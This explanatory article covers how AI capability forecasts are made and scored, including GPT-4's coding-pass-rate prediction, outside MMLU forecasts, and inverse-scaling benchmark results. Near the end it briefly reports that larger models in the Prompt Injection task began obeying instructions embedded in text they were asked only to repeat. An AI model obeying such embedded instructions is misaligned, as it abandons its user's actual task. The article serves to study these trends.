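# Predicting what frontier AI models will be able to do: forecasts that held and forecasts that failed

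## What counts as predicting a capability in advance

A capability forecast is a prediction of how well an AI model will do at a specific task, made before anyone knows the result. Since 2021, developers, independent researchers and professional forecasters have made many such forecasts about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some came close and others missed badly. Judging them requires some knowledge of how developers build and test these models, and rules for deciding what counts as an error.

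### Training, compute and loss

A large language model learns mostly in a first stage, pretraining. The model works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, take minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one, then average over the text:

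$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$ and gives the same information.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

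Loss falls very regularly as compute increases. A scaling law is a fitted formula for this kind of relation, and the simplest is a power law, $L = aC^{-b}$, where $L$ is loss, $C$ is compute, and $a$ and $b$ come from the data. It is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. The line cannot continue forever, because text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, but OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), extended an earlier trend by another factor of a hundred in compute and found only small deviations. This regularity is worth a lot of money to developers, who can estimate roughly what loss a large training run will reach before paying for it.

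### Benchmarks and saturation

People outside laboratories mostly want to know whether a model can write a working program or pass an exam, not what its loss is. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of questions the model answers correctly. For coding problems, it is often a pass rate, the share of the model's sampled answers that pass the problem's tests.

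A benchmark is only informative in the middle of its range. On a four-option test, a model can get 25% by guessing. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer tell models apart, which can happen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark of reproducing research results, and that they had saturated it fifteen months later.

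### What pretraining loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This stage produces reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

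Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates, show how much that can matter. The right-hand column is Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Ranking these models by loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it comes third. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet their scores differ by 15.5 points. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) remarks that this gap opened after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and score 130, 133 and 140.

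In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much of the recent progress in reasoning models with public parameters occurred without better pretraining. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

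Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, though they have a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the pass rate on held-out problems. In the notation of a later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting performance, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the climb is. Performance is hard to forecast because the ceiling becomes clear only late in a run. In the 2026 paper's tests, extrapolation up to about twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics and more erratic in coding and planning. That range is much shorter than the factor of a hundred for GPT-3's loss, although the comparison is rough because pass rates and loss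 are different quantities.

The relation between training compute and capability also changes as methods improve. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. A trend line relating compute to capability therefore goes out of date, even if it was accurate when drawn.

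### Three kinds of evidence

A registered forecast is one written down before the outcome could be known. To be very useful, it has to specify the task, the scoring rule, and the date or model. It should also specify the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra computation that testers may use to get the model's best performance. Otherwise people can argue afterwards about whether the forecast came true. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had this problem when it examined a prediction by Anthropic about very powerful AI. Some of the automation involved would be messy and slow to judge, and it was unclear what probability Anthropic gave the prediction.

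A backtest applies a forecasting method to outcomes that have already happened, with the later data held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to past results on four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Backtests take little effort, so a researcher can run hundreds of them, while only a handful of registered forecasts exist.

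But the researcher already knows which benchmarks took off and which trends changed, and that knowledge can influence the choice of data or curve. They can also try many methods and publish the one that worked. Suppose each of twenty worthless methods independently has a 10% chance of coming close to the actual outcome by luck. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

An explanation given after the result is known is no evidence of foresight, because the person giving it ran no risk of being wrong. If a model suddenly learns arithmetic, someone can say that scale was bound to produce the ability, but if the model had failed, they could have said that arithmetic is hard to learn from text. The explanation may well be correct even so.

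A forecast counts in full only if it was registered before the result, because its author then had only what people knew at the time and could have been publicly wrong. Even then, one correct forecast may be luck, and one picked out of a hundred forgotten forecasts is weak evidence. Someone besides the author also needs to be able to confirm the date, because when a forecast first appears together with the result, readers have only the author's word that it came first.

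### Who makes the forecasts

Developers can forecast a large model's capabilities by training a series of small models with the recipe they intend for the large one, fitting a curve to the results, and extrapolating it to the large model's compute. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding pass rates is the best-known case. Such forecasts are the most controlled kind, at least while the recipe stays the same, because the developer knows the data, the recipe and the compute.

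Outsiders have only public results, which they usually plot against release dates or estimated compute. The models they plot come from different companies and differ in many ways besides size. To forecast by date, outsiders also have to predict how much compute companies will use and what capabilities it will produce. A developer forecasting a run it has already planned only has to predict the capabilities.

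Other forecasts rely on the judgement of surveyed researchers, bettors, or superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). People can account for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips, but when they are wrong, it can be hard to tell why. In practice the methods mix, since a sensible forecaster often starts from a trend line and then adjusts the prediction.

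### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the error in percentage points, the gap between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 50% is off by 20 points if the result is 70%. The error in years is the gap between the date forecast for a given score and the date models reached it. A forecast can be close on one measure and far off on the other. If the research-reproduction benchmark went from 20% to, say, 95% in its fifteen months, it rose by five points a month on average, so a forecast only three months off would have missed by 15 points.

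Another weakness of percentage points is that equal gains can remove different shares of a model's mistakes. A ten-point gain from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them, while one from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius.

Neither error reflects how sure the forecaster was. Suppose the best model scores 20% on some benchmark at the start of a year. Ann forecasts 50% by the end of the year, with an 80% interval from 25% to 75%, meaning she thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will fall in that range. Ben also forecasts 50%, but his 80% interval runs from 45% to 55%. The result is 70%.

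Both forecasts were 20 points too low. If scores rose steadily, models passed 50% after about seven months, so both forecasts were also almost five months late. Ann's interval included the result, but Ben had all but ruled it out, because it lies well outside his interval.

Scoring should penalize wide intervals, because otherwise forecasters could always answer "between 0% and 100%" and never be wrong. One standard method, the interval score, adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For 80% intervals, the penalty is ten times how far the result falls outside the interval. Ann scores 50, all of it from width. Ben scores 160, with 10 from width and 150 from missing by 15 points.

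Ann's forecast also beats Ben's on the yes-or-no question of whether the score would pass 60%, which it did. If both forecasts follow a bell curve, Ann's implies a chance of about 30% and Ben's about 0.5%. The Brier score for such a question is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and Ann scores 0.48 to Ben's 0.99. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten both, so Ann's forecast was too low, even though she stated her uncertainty honestly. One question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but over many forecasts, about four in five results should fall inside the forecaster's 80% intervals.

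### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

Capabilities are hard to forecast even though loss is predictable. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) gave the classic description of this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They wrote that a model's general performance improves smoothly with scale, but a particular skill can appear abruptly, and that it was not clear when or why this would happen. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so ability at it can change quickly while overall loss barely moves.

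Their main example is three-digit addition. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on 2,000 random sums, with some solved examples in the prompt, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. The results table in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the accuracy at each size. The last column shows the same models' scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible ending for a short passage.

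| Parameters | Three-digit addition | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 33.5% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 43.1% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 51.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 54.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 62.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 67.3% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 71.3% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 79.3% |

Memorised sums do not explain the jump. OpenAI searched the training data for the test's addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000.

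Forecasts of the bottom row from the rows above it miss by much more on addition than on HellaSwag. For addition, a power law through the 125-million and 6.7-billion models predicts about 4%, which is 76 points too low, and one through the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models predicts far above 100%. For HellaSwag, a straight line against the logarithm of model size, drawn from the smallest model to the 13-billion one, predicts about 92%, which is 13 points too high.

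Some of the abruptness may come from the measurement. The table has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from it how sudden the rise was. The scoring may also contribute, because an answer with any wrong digit counts as wrong. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently with the same probability, overall accuracies of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% correspond to about 21%, 44% and 93% per digit. That is still a steep climb, but it starts much earlier. In real addition, digits depend on each other through carrying, and forgetting to carry a 1 was one of GPT-3's frequent mistakes.

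There is also more direct evidence of gradual underlying improvement. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) measured the loss on only the correct answer to arithmetic problems and a simple factual question, and found that it improved smoothly with model size. The answers still changed in stages. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave almost no probability to the right names. Larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest got both right. A forecaster who records how much probability small models give to the right answer may therefore see progress even when their scores are close to zero.

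## GPT-4's coding pass rates, predicted before training ended

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. While the model was still training, OpenAI staff predicted its final loss and how often it would solve certain programming problems. They based both predictions on models trained with a tiny fraction of its compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both predictions.

### The loss forecast

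The loss forecast was partly a check on OpenAI's engineering. If GPT-4's loss had ended well above the forecast, OpenAI would have had reason to look for a fault. A developer can train a small model dozens of times with different settings and keep the best version, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore wanted software and settings that behave predictably at every size. It explains in the model's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that it had rebuilt its training system over two years and used GPT-3.5 as a first test run.

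Staff fitted the following curve to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The constant matters a lot when extrapolating this far. In an invented example, models with a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute have losses of 1.80, 1.60 and 1.45. If $c$ is 1.0, the removable part of the loss is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. After four more tenfold increases, the removable part is 0.14 and the forecast loss is 1.14. Leaving out the constant and repeating the last proportional fall, about 9%, for each increase would give a forecast of 0.98, which is below $c$.

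OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. It measured loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, so GPT-4 could not do well by memorising it. Years later, OpenAI staff discussing GPT-4.5 still called that codebase their best held-out test, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Judging by a graph, GPT-4's final loss appears to have matched the forecast. OpenAI calls the accuracy high but gives no figure for the error.

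### From loss to working programs

To forecast how often GPT-4's programs would run correctly, OpenAI used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The model reads a description of a function and writes the code, and a set of tests checks whether it works. OpenAI found that over a suitable set of problems $P$, pass rates approximately follow a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

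The left-hand side is the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems, with the sign reversed. A model that always passes gets 0, and higher values are worse. Averaging is necessary because a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one on a single problem.

OpenAI does not explain why it used logarithms instead of the plain score, but they have two advantages. The first is that they make early improvements easier to see. One wrong token can break a program, just as one wrong digit made GPT-3's sums wrong. If 50 independent tokens must all be right, raising accuracy per token from 90% to 95% to 98% raises the pass rate from 0.5% to 8% to 36%. The negative logarithms are 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0, so the first improvement is as visible as the second. Logarithms also turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum. Loss is calculated from a similar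 sum, so it is less surprising that the logarithm of the pass rate follows a similar curve.

The disadvantage is that the average no longer corresponds to the familiar score. Undoing the logarithm gives a geometric mean, which low values pull down sharply. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% has an ordinary average of 50% and a geometric mean of 30%.

The formula can't handle a problem that a model never solves, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tester draws 1,000 samples, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no success. If one sample succeeds, the estimate is 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. OpenAI therefore restricted the analysis to a set of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of samples.

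That restriction may slightly distort the fit. A weak model is more likely to qualify on a hard problem if it got lucky, so its measured pass rate tends to be too high. Improvement with compute then looks slower than it is, and the forecast comes out too low. More samples would reduce the effect, but OpenAI does not state how many it drew.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecasts, presumably because the small models solved them too rarely to measure. It sorted the remaining 149 into six buckets by difficulty, based on how the smaller models had done. Sorting by GPT-4's own results would have made the test unfair by letting the outcome influence the groups. Separate buckets make sense because a small model's pass rate can be easy to measure on simple problems but too low to measure on hard ones. OpenAI then extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.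 It registered the predictions internally before training finished, using only information available before training began.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. GPT-4's compute is set to 1, and the negative mean log pass rate for one bucket is 3.0, 2.4 and 1.92 for models trained with $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ of that compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this value by 0.8, so $10^{-k} = 0.8$ and $k$ is about 0.097. Reaching GPT-4's compute takes three more tenfold increases, which bring the value to 0.98. This is also the value of $\alpha$, because $C = 1$ for GPT-4. The forecast for the geometric mean pass rate is $e^{-0.98}$, or about 37%.

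The last two columns show what would happen if the factor changed to 0.75 just after the largest small model.

| Compute | Value at a steady 0.8 | Pass rate | Value if 0.75 after $10^{-3}$ | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 | 5% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 2.40 | 9% | 2.40 | 9% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.92 | 15% | 1.92 | 15% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 1.54 | 22% | 1.44 | 24% |
| $10^{-1}$ | 1.23 | 29% | 1.08 | 34% |
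| 1 | 0.98 | 37% | 0.81 | 44% |

The forecaster sees only the first three rows, which are the same in both cases. A modest change of slope beyond them changes the answer by seven points. The forecast therefore assumes that the trend continues through another factor of a thousand, which cannot be checked against the data.

### How close GPT-4 came

OpenAI published a graph for the third-easiest bucket, which contains 23 problems, and GPT-4's result falls on the predicted curve. OpenAI writes that the predictions did "almost as well" on the other five buckets, the main exception being the easiest, where GPT-4 fell short of the forecast. It gives no numbers for any bucket, so the errors can't be stated in percentage points.

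OpenAI doesn't explain why its forecast missed on the easiest problems, but the formula may be part of the reason. Unlike the loss curve, it has no constant term, so it implies that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. An ambiguous description or a faulty test could keep a problem's pass rate below that no matter how much compute is used. When the predicted rate is near 100%, one such problem has a large effect. Suppose the forecast for 25 easy problems is a geometric mean of 98%, and GPT-4 passes 24 of them 99% of the time and the last one 40% of the time. The geometric mean is then about 95.5%, only 2.5 points below the forecast, but the quantity that OpenAI was forecasting is more than twice the predicted value.

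### What the success is evidence for

The successful forecast covered only the 23 problems in the graph, which are 14% of one benchmark, HumanEval. OpenAI published no advance forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Nobody could have calculated that score precisely from the bucket forecasts, because they are geometric means and exclude 15 problems, or 9% of the benchmark.

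Few users care about the mean log pass rate on 23 short functions. OpenAI published no forecasts of the results they might have liked to know in advance. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%, and it solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. To its credit, OpenAI claimed only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and it named a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend from smaller models had reversed.

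Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the graphs give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI disclosed neither the total nor the model's size. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason for the secrecy was competition. OpenAI published the prediction and the result in the same document, so readers have only its word for when it made the prediction. There is no particular reason to doubt that date, but readers also don't know whether OpenAI registered forecasts for other benchmarks and left them out.

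Other researchers have tested this kind of prediction on models they could inspect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes itself as the first systematic attempt to verify the claim in OpenAI's report. The team predicted the code-generation performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, and reported a deviation of 0.05%. Their evaluation method, PassUntil, avoids pass rates of zero by sampling until the model produces a correct answer. They also found that some abilities improved at an accelerating rate, which the standard scaling formula could not fit.

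A later backtest gave less encouraging results for predictions far beyond the fitted data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested many saved versions of Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Their formula resembles OpenAI's but takes the logarithm of the average pass rate, instead of averaging the logarithms, and adds a constant term. They fitted it to the versions trained with less compute and predicted the pass rate of the one trained with the most.

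With one attempt per problem, the predictions were reliable only when the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI had extrapolated ten times further. Once the predictions were reliable, the error was about 10% of the negative log pass rate. An error of that size would change the 37% forecast in the worked example above to somewhere between 34% and 41%, which is still useful.

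The constant term can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it at about 2 for one attempt per problem, which, taken literally, means that no amount of compute would lift the pass rate above about 14%. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, although OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data and put worked examples in the prompt. A curve can be decent for a hundredfold extrapolation within one family of models and still be badly wrong about the highest pass rate that models can reach.

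The Pythia result does not show that OpenAI was lucky, because OpenAI's models were much larger, its task was different, and it had chosen problems on which small models' pass rates were measurable. It is probably true that pass rates on suitable problems improve smoothly when the training recipe stays fixed, and that a developer who controls the recipe can use this to make forecasts. OpenAI's forecast is much weaker evidence about capabilities that small models never show, because its method excludes those by design.

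### An outsider's forecast of the same model

People outside OpenAI were also making predictions. But *gpt-4 prediction*, a blog post from before the release, gave no specific numbers, on the ground that nobody could give them in a way that was "more than trivially informed".

Stephen McAleese tried anyway. McAleese (2023), in *GPT-4 Predictions*, published a forecast in February, about a month before the release. The first step was to guess the training compute. McAleese assumed 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for one to six months, which gave a median of $5.63 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 18 times GPT-3's total. Following DeepMind's research on how to divide compute between model size and data, McAleese then assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. A formula from the same DeepMind work turns the number of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ into a loss:

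$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For GPT-4 this comes to $1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12$, or about 1.87. In the last step, McAleese fitted a straight line relating loss to accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The fit used five earlier models, whose losses were also calculated with the formula.

| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
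| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% |

The line predicted 79.4% for GPT-4, according to McAleese's *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (the text of the original post has 78.9%). GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the forecast was 7 points too low. McAleese called this fairly accurate, with a percent error of 8.1%. A commenter objected that scores near the ceiling should be judged by mistakes, and that McAleese had overestimated those by about 50%, predicting that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong when it got 13.6% wrong. The commenter has a point, but the forecast was still better than predicting no change from the previous record of 75.2%, which would have been off by 11 points.

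The forecast was low largely because its compute estimate was low. Epoch AI later put GPT-4's training compute at about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly four times McAleese's median. Scaling parameters and tokens in proportion to use that much compute gives a model with about 400 billion parameters, trained on 9.2 trillion tokens. Its calculated loss is 1.83, and the same line gives a score of about 87%, almost exactly the real one. McAleese also blamed the framework's neglect of algorithmic advances, which is plausible, but the compute error is enough to account for the whole gap.

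The line is still not trustworthy. GPT-3 and Gopher have nearly equal calculated losses, yet their scores differ by 16 points, and the line misses GPT-3 by about 9 points even though GPT-3 is one of the models it was fitted to. A 7-point error on GPT-4 is therefore unsurprising. The line also reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77, while the loss formula allows values down to 1.69, so it would soon have predicted scores above 100%.

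In the retrospective, McAleese suggested that the same forecast could have been made in early 2021 without losing much accuracy, but this is doubtful because most of the inputs came later. The loss formula and the results for Chinchilla and PaLM date from 2022, and Gopher's results appeared only at the end of 2021. A line through just GPT-J and GPT-3 would have predicted about 60% for GPT-4, even if the loss of 1.87 had been known.

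McAleese also predicted that GPT-4 would handle only text, but it accepts images too. A guess that it could take in 8,192 tokens at once was right for one version, but OpenAI also offered a version that could take in four times as many. OpenAI did not have to guess any of these properties or the compute.

### Predictions registered since then

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, after the coding forecast, it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. In the announcement, it described predicting capabilities further and further ahead as critical for safety.

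OpenAI does not appear to have published another registered forecast of this kind, though it may well make them privately, since it has strong commercial reasons to. It was much vaguer in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* from February 2025, writing that it was still exploring the model's capabilities and was eager to see people use it in unexpected ways. Meta described a benchmark forecast for Llama 3 but, like OpenAI, published it alongside the result.

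Marin, an open AI development project with far smaller models, has come closest to what OpenAI proposed. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of those models, reports a pre-registered forecast for Marin's largest Delphi run (25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and $10^{23}$ operations of training compute). The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Marin publishes the models, so others can check the fit.

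Marin also forecasts MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores, using a two-step regression, whereas OpenAI predicted pass rates directly from compute. Which approach is better is not settled, but Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found the direct approach simpler and more accurate than earlier two-stage methods.

In 2026 Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for another run, again with $10^{23}$ operations. This model was a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters are used for each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the actual loss was lower than predicted, which is better for the model but still a forecasting error. Both runs used less than a two-hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so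 they show that public registration is practical but not how well it would work at the frontier.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that developers state before training what capability level they expect a model to reach, and supply other information that governments can use to check the prediction. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-4, its forecasts for all six buckets of coding problems would be on record, and nobody would have to take OpenAI's word for when it made the forecast.

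## Tasks on which larger models did worse, until GPT-4

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding results because pass rates had risen steadily across smaller models. On some other tasks, accuracy fell as models grew, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. One such task was Hindsight Neglect, a set of questions about bets. GPT-4 got every question right, though anyone who extended the trend from smaller models would have predicted a very low score.

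Inverse scaling could arise because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. Larger models are better at this, so on a question that many people get wrong, they may be more likely to repeat the wrong answer.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a contest from June to October 2022 to find tasks on which larger models did worse (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, results for several sizes of GPT-3, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case a task only exploited quirks of GPT-3. They also had crowd workers check the answers, because labelling wrong answers as right can make larger models appear to do worse.

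The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, but none won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world.

The organisers proposed four causes. In four of the winning tasks, memorised text seems to override the prompt. One prompt in Memo Trap, for example, calls for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but larger models tend to choose "fonder". Another four contain an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. When asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, for example, larger models often choose "dog". The organisers attributed larger models' worse results on Modus Tollens, a test of simple logic, to imitation of human reasoning errors. In the last two tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains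 solved examples that are correct but misleading.

### A lucky bet

An anonymous entrant, "The Floating Droid", submitted Hindsight Neglect. Each prompt starts with ten solved examples that ask whether someone made the right decision by playing a game of chance. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer is no. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of earning $250. He plays and earns $250, and the answer is yes.

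In the real question, which comes next, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The model has to say whether he made the right decision.

The expected value of the bet is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70$$

David was lucky, but it was a bad bet, so the right answer is no. (The first-round announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, puts the expected loss at $44, a slip that does not affect the answer.)

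All ten solved examples fit both the rule that a bet is right if its expected value is positive and the rule that it is right if the player wins. The two rules give different answers to the final question. The smallest models guessed, scoring around 50%. Mid-sized models learned the rule about winning and answered yes, so they scored well below 50%.

A commenter on the announcement objected that this isn't clearly a mistake, since the examples support both rules, and predicted that people would also do poorly. The organisers replied that crowd workers had always agreed with the official answers. This answers the prediction well, but the prompt still doesn't state the rule.

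According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4.

### Which trends reversed

Evidence of a reversal appeared four months before GPT-4's release. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Tay and Le (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest PaLM used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On several tasks, accuracy fell and then rose again as the models got larger, a pattern they called U-shaped scaling.

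The table gives the results from the final version of the paper by Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023). The last column shows the largest model's scores with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a solved example leads the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Scores are percentages, except for Prompt Injection, where they are losses.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, chain-of-thought |
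|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 43.1 |
| Negation QA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 99.9 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |
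| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | not tested |

The final version counts the first six tasks as U-shaped, Repetitive Algebra as improving throughout, and the last four as still inverse. A version from February 2023 counted ten of the eleven as U-shaped. The two versions seem to differ mostly in how they define U-shaped, because three of the last four tasks improved slightly at the largest size and only Redefine got worse at every step.

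The organisers questioned the importance of some of the reversals because the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Negation QA. The larger models also did worse on Modus Tollens, but the smallest model's perfect score there means little because the correct answer to every question is yes. The largest model scored higher than the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

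The organisers also obtained GPT-4 results for five tasks other than Hindsight Neglect. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. On Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model, so a forecast that extended the falling trend would have been right. The organisers doubted that GPT-4 belonged in the same series as its predecessors, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

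Performance can also get worse after first improving with scale. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying any instruction inside it. Across the contest's models, loss fell up to about $10^{21}$ operations of training compute and then rose, probably because more capable models began to follow the instruction.

### What chain-of-thought changed

In the earlier version of Wei and colleagues' paper, the solved example for Hindsight Neglect works out a bet's expected earnings and losses before answering. In the final version, chain-of-thought prompting raised the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.8% to 90.8%, and accuracy no longer fell as models got larger.

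Part of such gains can come just from seeing an example. On the Into the Unknown task, the largest model scored 36.7% with the original prompt, 47.5% with a solved example, and 83.4% when the same example included reasoning. Most of the improvement on that task came from the reasoning.

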